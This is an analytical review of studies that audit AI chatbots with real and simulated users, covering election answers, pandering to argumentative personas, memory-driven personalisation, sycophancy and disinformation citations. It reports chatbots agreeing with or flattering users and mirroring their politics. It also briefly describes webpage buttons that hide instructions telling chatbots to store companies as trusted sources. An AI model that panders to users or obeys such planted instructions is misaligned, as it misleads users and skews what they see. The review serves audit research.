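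Most of the changes were small. On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how the vote would divide by income. The next day it declined again but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic. Answers also varied from day to day without any lasting shift, even though the team had set the models' randomness to zero. Some apparent patterns in the search agents' answers came from the study's limit of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, which cut off many answers before their main point.

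Some versions of each question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". All the models without web access reacted to these cues, Gemini 1.0 Pro the most and GPT-4 generally the least. GPT-4o reacted mainly to political party. Asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emphasised access and affordability to a Democrat, and smaller government and consumer choice to a Republican. Some of the measured difference is noise. The team asked each version only once a day, so it had no exact duplicates from which to estimate that noise, and it used questions about election procedure as a rough baseline instead. The distance shows that an answer changed, but not whether it became more partisan.

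Many models refused to predict the winner, so the team tried to infer a prediction from the models' guesses about exit polls. For example, if a model guesses that 20% of Harris voters, 40% of Trump voters and 30% of all voters would give a certain answer, those guesses imply an even split in a two-candidate race. But GPT-4o's guesses were sometimes impossible under any split. When asked about whether life would be better for the next generation, it gave a lower figure for all voters than for the supporters of any candidate. Guesses on other questions implied different winners, so the method showed inconsistency in the guesses more than it uncovered a hidden forecast.

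Cen and colleagues would have preferred to study chatbots, because most people use them and they often behave differently from models accessed through an API. But at the time, chatbots limited the number of messages, and it was hard to stop past chats from affecting new answers. The team would have needed new accounts every day.

### Following the 2026 midterms

Because researchers can't go back and ask a chatbot what it would have told a voter last month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, argues that they should put the same questions to chatbots every day or week instead of relying on one-off audits. Hagar reused the LLM Election Observatory's questions about the consequences of the 2026 midterms and the role of fraud. These resemble questions about repercussions and misinformation in the 2024 survey, which should allow some comparison between the two elections.

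Other audits cover a shorter period but use more specific questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), evaluated the accuracy and sources of answers to voters' questions. ISD gave each of six models 400 prompts tailored to ten states, chosen partly because their voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute. A national survey could miss state-specific errors, such as giving a Georgia voter last year's rules.

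### A persona argues with ChatGPT

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots behave when users argue with them, which single questions can't show. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five personas, ranging from a left-wing activist to a right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The personas discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and xAI's Grok, arguing for their views without naming their ideology. The team repeated each of the 15 combinations of persona and tone 100 times in January and February 2026. The study's supplement does not specify whether the team reached the chatbots through an API or the product, or whether it used logged-in accounts, so it is unclear how closely the results match what the public sees.

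The team checked the personas in three ways. First, it found that a persona's opening statements were similar across repetitions. Second, it showed the openings to GPT-4o, which identified the topic 92% to 99% of the time but had more trouble identifying the speaker. GPT-4o labelled 36% of the extreme conservative's openings as those of an extreme liberal. It recognised the sympathetic tone only 11% of the time, usually labelling it as curious, so comparisons between those two tones mean little. Third, GPT-4o read whole conversations to judge whether the persona had kept to its position. In most conditions, the persona kept to it in more than 85% of conversations. The curious centrist gave up its position on elections most often, in 11% of conversations.

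*AI Pandering*, a preprint, measured agreement by having the persona end the chat with one code word if it had convinced the chatbot and another if it saw no prospect of doing so. The abstract reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The embeddings of each message and its reply were more similar than those of messages and replies paired at random from different conversations, but a detailed rebuttal can also resemble the message it rebuts.

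The 60–90% agreement rate is hard to interpret because the personas made different claims, many of them reasonable. One persona argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, and another that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself. Bisbee and colleagues treat agreement above 50% as evidence of pandering, but there is no reason to expect an unbiased chatbot to agree half the time. A better test would give the same claims to a liberal and a conservative persona, to separate the chatbot's reaction to the claim from its reaction to the person.

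The persona also judged for itself whether it had won. Conversations ended in agreement 50% to 89% of the time when the persona was confrontational, depending on its politics, and 68% to 98% when it was sympathetic. These rates conflict with the abstract's statement that pandering is strongest with confrontational personas. Perhaps a confrontational persona is harder to satisfy.

The factual questions that followed each conversation are stronger evidence, because every persona asked them in the same words. Asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave the extreme conservative an explicit "no" in about 60–70% of answers, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. In the other answers, it often acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no to every persona almost every time.

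### Whether the politics carried over

Bisbee and colleagues varied the order of the three topics to test whether pandering persisted. The similarity between messages and replies rose by 0.0055 with each successive topic, or about 0.01 from the first to the third, which is small compared with typical values of 0.70 to 0.79. All three topics were political, and the study did not test whether a chatbot remembers a user's politics in a separate chat days later.

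Requests for restaurants and books are a better test of whether politics affects unrelated answers. If politics had no effect on ChatGPT's recommendations, each of the five personas should have received about 20% of those for health-food and vegan restaurants. The extreme liberal persona received 39%, but these restaurants made up only about 1% of ChatGPT's recommendations even to that persona. Grok recommended what the study calls "ethnic" food about twice as often to centrists and mainstream liberals as to conservatives. Neither chatbot's recommendations of American food, bars or Italian restaurants differed much between personas.

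The differences were larger for books. The team classified 61 authors, who accounted for about half of all recommendations, as left, centre or right. Of Grok's recommendations of left-leaning authors, 65% went to the extreme liberal and 1% to the extreme conservative. For ChatGPT, the figures were 29% and 14%. Two-thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the extreme conservative.

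Someone who has just argued at length about elections may well want a political book. The restaurant result is much smaller, but it is the clearer case of a chatbot inferring a taste the user never expressed, because the personas' instructions gave them no dietary preferences. An auditor could have every persona ask for a steakhouse to check whether a stated preference overrides the inference.

### The check against real conversations

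Real users rarely argue as consistently as these personas, so Bisbee and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website offering access to OpenAI's models. They measured whether the chatbot adopted the user's political vocabulary. They scored both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies using a list of 60 pairs of terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". Each conservative term counted as +1 and each liberal term as −1, and they scaled the total to run from −1 to +1. They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

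Across 7,674 conversations, the chatbot's score rose by 0.32 for each one-point rise in the user's score. The chatbot would therefore score 0.64 higher with a user who used only conservative terms than with one who used only liberal terms. The estimate was almost the same after adjusting for topic, country and model. The estimate rose to 0.42 when the team compared different conversations by the same person, so the chatbot seems to respond to the wording of the current conversation and not just to differences between people.

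This is good evidence that the chatbot repeats users' words, but weaker evidence that it panders to their politics. People pick up each other's words too, and a reply that there is "no evidence of widespread voter fraud" counts as conservative framing even though it rejects the claim. Some of the pairs also aren't synonyms. "Voter fraud" and "voter suppression" are different accusations, so a chatbot that stays on the subject has to use the user's term.

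### What chatbots store about real users

The personas in the pandering audit revealed their politics by arguing, but a chatbot with memory may already have such information when a conversation starts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people. The system created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. Users may have mentioned the facts in a chat without asking for them to influence later answers. In another study, of 38 people, memory made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and to mirror their political views.

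Memory also makes it harder to keep test accounts clean. According to the article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found that ChatGPT and similar systems sometimes bring back memories that the user has deleted, so deleting a test account's memories may not fully reset it. Microsoft's researchers identified 31 companies whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contained hidden instructions telling chatbots to remember the companies as trusted sources. Clicking one of these buttons could give a test account a preference the auditor didn't plan.

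According to the article, published in April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the presentation of news sources, but this is true only of some kinds of personalisation. In the pandering preprint, posted a month earlier, Grok gave the two conservative personas 95% of its recommendations of right-rated outlets, though in response to a conversation rather than a stored memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, had also examined how ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions affect its answers to users with different political views. Hagar later tested how memory affects news citations, but on his own agent.

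### How the prompts change a headline rate

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a rate of 5% a month later.

The study used 13 prompts, entered manually on the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. It ran four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. The article does not specify whether the instances were logged in. Baseline noise was highest for Gemini, whose instances disagreed 17% of the time on whether an answer supported a false claim, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

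| Prompts | Answers | Answers that cite a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 3 on false claims that the media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 on obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| All 13 | 416 | 34 (8%) |

How often the chatbots cited Pravda depended on which claims the audit tested. They never cited it in answers about widely debunked claims, but did in one in eight answers about obscure ones. Most of the answers that cited Pravda also cautioned readers about the claims, and only four used it to support a false one.

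But the prompts can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Even if all 21 were among the 160 answers to prompts adapted from NewsGuard, the rate for that group would be 13%. The remaining difference could come from the choice of chatbots, changes to the products or the scoring. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for counting some claims that the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. Both audits used prompts designed around known falsehoods, so neither rate shows how often ordinary users see false claims.

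The researchers conclude that Pravda sites appear because reliable sources don't cover the obscure claims, not because Russia has manipulated the models. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a campaign to publish on subjects nobody else covers. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create such a gap in coverage on purpose.

The definition of failure can change a rate just as much. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Reporting separate rates, as De la Fuente and colleagues do for ordinary voters' questions and adversarial ones, helps readers see what each figure means.

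### Five barriers to testing health chatbots

Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried to audit the health advice that chatbots give in conditions close to ordinary use. They created profiles of patients who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about vaccination and reproduction into conversations. They describe five barriers they encountered but give no rates of good or bad advice, so the paper is useful mainly as an account of one team's experience with the method.

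Question design was one barrier to detecting personalisation. Factual questions tended to get the same answer whoever asked, but problems could emerge later in a conversation, so a stable answer to one question doesn't rule out personalisation. An auditor could script a patient who repeatedly plays down chest pain and record whether the chatbot keeps urging him to get help.

The team also struggled to simulate users, because companies don't disclose whether location, cookies, past chats or subscription plan affect the answers. An auditor should include duplicate accounts and check that the chatbot has detected the feature being varied. If it can't name a nearby pharmacy, for example, it may not have access to the user's location, and finding no difference between locations would be weak evidence that location doesn't affect the answers.

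Rate limits, bot detection and contract terms have restricted large-scale testing in the browser. One compromise is to run the full set of prompts through the API and a small random sample of them by hand in the product. If the two sets of answers differ, the auditor shouldn't apply the API results to the product.

Evaluating the answers was difficult because an accurate answer can still reassure a patient too much or leave out a warning. Language models can score many answers quickly, but they may share the tested chatbot's bias toward agreeable replies. Bisbee and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4o to assess conversations in which GPT-4o had taken part. Auditors could check the model's scores against those of clinicians who rate a sample without knowing which patient profile produced each answer.

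The last barrier is that products change without a version number that outsiders can cite. Auditors should save dated transcripts and regularly repeat a few fixed questions. Cen and colleagues' survey shows that repeating questions can reveal a change even when nobody can identify its cause. Companies sometimes announce changes. In an update dated 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported that ChatGPT now included voting information from the organisation Democracy Works. A September audit of ChatGPT's voting answers may therefore not describe what people saw in the last two weeks before the midterms.

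## Whether synthetic and real users receive the same answers

The findings of an audit with simulated users apply to the public only if the system gives those users the same answers it gives real people. This condition concerns only the system's output. A simulated user whose writing is nothing like a person's can still get the recommendations a person would get, so testing whether simulated users behave like people is a separate task.

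Researchers compare offline and field evaluations of a model. In an offline evaluation, they send the model separate questions with no user history, usually through an API. In a field evaluation, real users ask the product the same questions through their own logged-in accounts. Researchers can add an invented history to the offline questions to try to get field results without recruiting people.

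### Thirteen prompts in 800 real accounts

For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The participants pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts, starting a new chat for each, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants, credit cards or companies the user might like. Of the other four, two came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement.

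For the offline evaluation, the team sent the same prompts repeatedly to the APIs of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models the participants were using. They also built three kinds of sock puppet by placing different text before each question:

| Sock puppet | Text before the question | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Random history | A past conversation of more than four turns | 100 conversations drawn at random from WildChat |
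| Retrieved history | A past conversation related to the question | The 100 closest matches among 478,000 WildChat conversations |
| Profile | A short description of the user | A one-line persona from one dataset and five personal statements from another |

The retrieved history imitates a harness that looks up relevant memories. The profile is the least realistic of the three because its two parts are unrelated. For example, random pairing could combine two descriptions from the preprint's appendix, a mayor who wants to improve a village's health services and a retired person with eight grandchildren.

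### Three measures of variety

The team measured how much the recommendations varied across 100 answers of five options each. The number of unique options counts every different recommendation once. Top-five coverage takes the five most common options and averages the share of answers that include each one, so high coverage means low variety. Entropy uses the frequencies of all the options:

H = −Σ p × ln p

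Here p is an option's share of all 500 recommendations. Entropy is low when a few options dominate and high when many options are about equally common. These invented cases show how the measures differ:

| 100 answers of five options | Unique options | Top-five coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 give the same list | 5 | 100% | 1.61 |
| 99 give the same list, and one gives five other options | 10 | 99% | 1.67 |
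| 50 give one list, and 50 give another with no overlap | 10 | 50% | 2.30 |
| No option appears twice | 500 | 1% | 6.21 |

The two middle rows have the same number of unique options, although in one of them nearly everyone gets the same list. A single odd answer can also change the count, which matters when participants copy answers by hand.

### What the real accounts received

When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, the offline runs recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in the real accounts. Across all nine questions, both chatbots and all three measures, answers in real accounts varied more than offline answers. They also varied more than answers to the two kinds of puppet with a chat history. Answers to the profile puppets tended to vary the most, often more than those to real users.

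An auditor who used only the API would therefore have greatly overestimated how often ChatGPT recommends Tesla. Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because the participants' accounts also ran with the product's own instructions and software. The study did not use fresh accounts, like those of Hannák and colleagues, to put the same questions to the product without any personal information.

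In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much chatbot answers differ between the API and the website, apart from any differences between users. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. They turned off memory and chat history, used a fresh browser profile for each trial, and submitted each question to the API and the website within seconds of each other. The API versions still scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. They were also more consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the website.

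Changing the API settings did not reliably remove the gap between the API and the website. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions made the API's answers about as unstable as the website's, but hardly changed the average accuracy gap. The companies may also serve different versions of a model through the API and the website, which outsiders can't check.

A 2-point difference in stability is much smaller than a fall from 93% to 35%, so personalisation probably accounts for much of the Tesla result. But benchmark questions have fixed answers, and answers to open requests for recommendations may depend more on a product's instructions. Some of the differences between the API and the website were also large. In one test, the model judges a personal conflict twice, with the moral roles reversed the second time. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the person asking in both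 versions 27% of the time through the API and 56% on the website. An auditor who compared real accounts only with the API could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of memory.

### Why equal variety is not enough

The profile puppets came closest to the variety of real accounts, and Wang, Ho and Koyejo consider them promising if researchers can also match the distribution of answers. That condition is demanding because none of the three measures covers which options the system recommended.

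Suppose a chatbot recommends one cuisine to each user. Real users get Italian 60% of the time, Mexican 30% and Ethiopian 10%. The puppets get Mexican 60% of the time, Ethiopian 30% and Italian 10%. The two groups have the same number of options, the same coverage and the same entropy, but very different dinners. A better comparison is the total variation distance, which keeps track of the names:

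D = ½ × Σ |p(real) − p(puppet)|

Here D is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 0.5, so half of the puppets' recommendations would have to change to match the real users'. A distance of 0 means the frequencies are identical, and 1 means the two groups share no options.

Even a distance of 0 would not show that each recommendation goes to the same kinds of people in both groups. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, examined who received which recommendations in the same field study. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. If it had recommended Grindr to an auditor's puppets equally often, but only to those whose profiles described queer men, the frequencies would have matched. The auditor would then have concluded that ChatGPT is good at inferring sexual orientation, when it was mostly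 wrong about real users. To represent real users, puppets must also elicit the mistakes a chatbot makes about them.

Real accounts also received some recommendations for specialised apps that never appeared when the team queried GPT-4o mini through the API. ChatGPT recommended an app aimed at queer people to 14 of its 77 queer participants, and BLK, an app for Black singles, to 6 of its 189 Black participants.

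Other answers hardly varied between people. Of the 387 participants for whom ChatGPT named cuisines, 378 got both Italian and Mexican. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues found little personalisation by race or gender overall, though haircuts were a clear exception. They argue that earlier simulated studies misrepresented how much personalisation happens in practice. Kantharuban and colleagues, for example, found substantial effects of race when the request stated it. A chatbot may react strongly to "I am Black" in a prompt and much less to scattered evidence of race in an ordinary account. Auditors who write a trait into a profile should therefore not assume that the effect they measure is typical for people who have that trait.

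### Answers to factual questions

Personal accounts also produced a wider spread of answers to the two MMLU questions. Participants' chatbots gave all four possible answers to one of them. Only the puppets with profiles came close to that spread, and they still chose the right answer more often.

These results can't show how often personalisation changes factual answers, because the researchers deliberately chose four benchmark questions whose answers already varied offline, and both MMLU questions came from college medicine. Copying errors could also have produced some of the rarest answers. The team checked 50 of the chat links participants submitted, and 32 worked and led to the right question. Four of those chats contained earlier conversation, against the instructions, and one had substantively incorrect content. The participants may not be typical users, since about half of the 1,606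 people who began the survey did not finish it, including some who didn't want to log in to a chatbot account.

The team then gave 514 MMLU questions to ten simulated users of each kind, but not to real users, because of the cost. Scores varied more between puppets than between repeated offline runs, and with Gemini the puppets consistently scored lower than any offline run. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one random-history puppet an answer that had not appeared in ten offline runs. Another ten offline runs would also have produced some new answers, so part of that 23% is baseline noise. The experiment shows that a synthetic history can change a benchmark score, but it did not test whether a real history would change the score in the same way.

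The figures are also dated, because the participants used the chatbots in April and May 2025 and the companies have since replaced both models and expanded their memory systems. The large gap between offline and real answers is a reason to repeat the comparison on current products, where the gap may be quite different.

### Real chat histories and sycophancy

Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave their history puppets conversations from strangers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead tested models with people's own conversations. They recruited 38 students at US colleges to use the study's chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens of conversation each.

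The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". They adapted the requests from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

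Each model answered under four conditions: with no context, with the student's own chat history, with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that history and an instruction to personalise, and with a synthetic history as long as the student's. The synthetic history consisted of random conversations that ChatGPT had generated about facts and writing tasks, and it contained nothing about the user.

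| Model | Sycophantic without context | Synthetic history | Own history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | No significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 started at 36%. The student's own history raised that figure by 2 percentage points, while the memory profile raised it by 33. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, did not change significantly with either. These changes are regression estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals, but the effects did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

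The comparison with synthetic histories is the most useful result for auditors. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, a synthetic history had about the same effect as the student's own, so most of the change seems to come from having a long conversation in the context, whoever it belongs to. Without that control, the researchers might have attributed all of Gemini's 12-point change to personalisation. For Llama, real histories added 10 points more than synthetic ones, but this comparison is less reliable because the team excluded 55% of the synthetic histories and 38% of the real ones after Llama responded to them with gibberish.

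The same problem can affect puppets with written profiles. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) builds its personas from randomly sampled traits, so that no single persona determines the result. The added text itself could still affect the result, and an auditor needs a neutral passage of similar length, like Hagar's houseplant memory, to rule that out.

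The memory profiles had much larger effects, but they came with the instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect may matter more than the user's history. They did not test an invented profile with the same instruction, so it is unknown whether a puppet's profile would also have raised Gemini's sycophancy by 45 points.

To measure political mirroring, the study had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a possible policy on each of ten political topics, with and without the student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, the history made no significant difference. But the explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views when the model could infer those views very accurately from the history. Columbia Journalism Review's summary of this study attributed the political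 effect to memory as well, but the political test used only chat histories.

A puppet that suits one outcome may therefore be useless for another. A random history may be enough to reproduce the effect of ordinary chats on a model's tendency to agree. To reproduce political mirroring, the history has to give the model about as many clues to the user's politics as real histories do. Even the students' own histories were tested through the APIs, so neither result comes from a field evaluation.

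### Calibrating puppets against a field sample

Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest that other researchers use their field data to validate and calibrate sock puppets, but do not try it themselves. An auditor of a current chatbot would need a new field sample, which can be small because it is used only to check the puppets.

Suppose 200 people each give the chatbot 12 prompts from their own accounts. They enter each prompt twice in fresh chats, to measure baseline noise, and once with personalisation turned off, to separate the effect of the product from the effect of the user. The auditor shuffles the prompts because an early question can influence a later answer when memory is on. Some prompts should state a preference, such as a request for a vegan restaurant. All nine recommendation prompts in the 2025 study were open-ended, so its results don't show whether a real user's history overrides a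 stated preference.

Participants can also share what the chatbot has stored about them. The 2025 survey offered ChatGPT users a 40-cent bonus for pasting in their saved memories, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses data donated by users to study ChatGPT's memory. With a participant's consent, the auditor can give that person's memories to a puppet and check whether it gets the same answers. If the puppet's answers match the person's about as often as the person's own two answers to the same question match, the puppet is as close as random variation in the answers allows.

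Next, the auditor calculates the total variation distance between the answers given to real users and to puppets for each prompt. Even two random halves of the field sample will differ a little, so the distance between them serves as a baseline. If the halves are 0.12 apart and 100 puppets are 0.30 away from either half, the puppets are getting different answers. If the puppets are only 0.13 away, the auditor can't distinguish them from real users with a sample of this size. The auditor should repeat the comparison within the groups that the audit is about, since vegan and meat-eating puppets could each get different answers from their real counterparts while the overall frequencies match.

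The auditor then adjusts the puppets, using only eight of the 12 prompts. If the puppets' answers vary too much, as they often did for puppets with profiles, the profiles may contain more personal information than a typical account. Many people do not set out to give a chatbot much to remember. In the 2025 field study, 68% of active ChatGPT users did not know it had a memory. The auditor could shorten the profiles, or leave some puppets without one, until the mix resembles the accounts in the sample.

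The four remaining prompts test whether the puppets match real users, preferably participants whose answers the auditor did not use for tuning. This test is needed because almost any set of puppets can be made to match eight prompts with enough adjustments. Two errors may also have cancelled out, for instance if overly detailed profiles made up for variation that the API lacks. If the puppets are shown different credit cards or news sources than the participants on the held-out prompts, the auditor can still use the puppets to find possible problems, but has to check those problems in real accounts before claiming that the public experiences them.

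Four short prompts aren't enough to validate puppets for longer tasks. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) combines automated experiments with a study in which participants build a personal website using their own ChatGPT accounts. A similar combination could extend the check to agents that work over many steps. The auditor would also need to collect new answers from real users after a major change to the model or its memory.

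Companies could help by giving researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution, and by explaining how personalisation works, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask. An auditor would still need a small independent field sample to check that the profiles the company chose produce the same answers its real users get.

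## Whether simulated users behave like people

Whether a simulated user behaves like a person can matter a great deal in a longer task, because the agent's next answer depends on what the user clicks, asks or complains about. It hardly matters when the auditor sends the agent only one fixed question. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated customers of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which recommends products in a chat window and suggests follow-up questions.

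### Forty shoppers and their digital twins

The team recruited 50 Americans online, and 40 finished the study. They answered a 15-minute survey about their background, shopping habits and personality, then completed two shopping tasks with Rufus. One group looked for a computer monitor and an outfit for a summer wedding, the other for an office chair and a hiking jacket. Each task had a budget, and participants put their choice in the basket without having to pay for it.

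The team then created a "digital twin" of each participant, a simulated user run by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The twin's persona combined the participant's survey answers with habits the team inferred from the shopping sessions, such as a focus on price. The twin clicked and typed on the live Amazon site, revised its plan after each step, and filled in the same questionnaire at the end.

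| Average per session, unless stated | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the conversation | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested follow-up questions used | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Length of first message | 14.8 tokens | 7.8 tokens |
| Length of all messages | 120 characters | 218 characters |
| Choices that duplicated another in the same group | 23% | 45% |
| Satisfaction with the chosen product, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.97 |

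The number of turns did not differ significantly between twins and people, but most people sent only one or two messages, which left little room for a difference. The order of actions differed much more, with an average similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins looked at more options than people did before deciding, but as a group they chose a narrower range of products.

A simulated twin and its human counterpart chose the same product in only 1.3% of sessions. This figure is hard to interpret because nobody repeated a task, so we don't know how often a person would choose the same monitor twice. The most favourable result is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues report an F1 score (a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.9 for the decision whether to buy. Every participant chose something, so a program that always put a product in the basket would have scored 1.

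People were significantly more satisfied with their products than the twins were. Their ratings of Rufus's helpfulness, coherence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly from the twins', although a study of 40 pairs could miss a moderate difference. The paper contradicts itself about which group more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search. In their written comments, the twins almost always praised Rufus and rarely mentioned problems, while people also described its failures. One participant complained that Rufus had got her gender wrong and shown her men's clothes, which an auditor of personalisation would want to know.

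These twins also had an advantage over most simulated users, because their personas drew on the behaviour they were supposed to reproduce. Personas invented by an auditor would probably match real behaviour less closely.

### An easy customer

A larger comparison found that simulated users make an agent's job easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The team had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers, all dealing with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

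To compare how often people and simulated users did something, the team computed

Score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

where M is the rate among simulated users and H the rate among people. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Zhou and colleagues combined many such scores with the agent's success rates and the users' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulated user, run by DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

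When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely became angry when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The human participants were also playing a role and lost no money if a refund failed, so real customers may be even harder for the agent to deal with.

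A real customer might ask for "somewhere nice on Friday" and mention being vegan only after seeing a list of steakhouses. A simulated customer is more likely to give the diet, budget and neighbourhood in the first message, which leaves the agent less reason to rely on past bookings. An audit of whether agents follow stated intent could then underestimate how often a user's history shapes the answer.

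The team tried to fix this by giving GPT-5-mini a prompt based on what they had learned about human customers. On 50 tasks, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Dou, Galley and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding in *SimulatorArena* (2025) that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in multi-turn evaluations of chat assistants. The two findings are compatible if simulated users inflate every assistant's success rate by about the same amount, since the ranking of the assistants could still be right.

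That defence fails if the error differs between groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With real users, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Judged by the average alone, the simulated users seem to represent the first group closely, but they overstate the agent's success with the second by about 11 percentage points.

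Simulated users matched people overall partly because their errors cancelled out. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that simulated users had always failed, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the team sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. The average error at each level of difficulty was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

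Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated users, who had no assigned dialect, so their study doesn't show how well a persona written for a particular group would perform. Their results do show that an audit can miss a real disparity if all its simulated users write in much the same way. The model playing the customer also matters. When the team switched it from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 and changed nothing else, the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

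### Persona drift

A simulated user can also change during a conversation. In *persona drift*, two simulated users start with the same persona but end up with different ones because the systems under test speak to them differently. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this "user drift" and illustrates it with two health coaches.

Suppose a researcher gives two copies of a language model the same persona, a 30-year-old man. One copy talks to a coach that discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other to a coach that keeps things general. The persona doesn't specify how fit the man is, so each copy assumes a fitness level that suits its conversation. The first may write like a serious athlete and the second like someone who seldom exercises. If the second copy rates its coach higher, the coach may be better, or the copy may be playing someone who is easier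 to please.

Suppose athletes are satisfied 40% of the time with either coach, and less active men 80% of the time. The simulated user acts like an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach and 20% of those with the general one. The technical coach's satisfaction rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%, and the general coach's is 72%, so the general coach appears 24 points better even though the two are equally good.

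In statistical terms, the man's fitness confounds the comparison. If A is the coach, L the written persona, X the traits it leaves out and Y the rating, the simulated experiment measures

E[Y | A, L] = Σ E[Y | A, X, L] × P(X | A, L)

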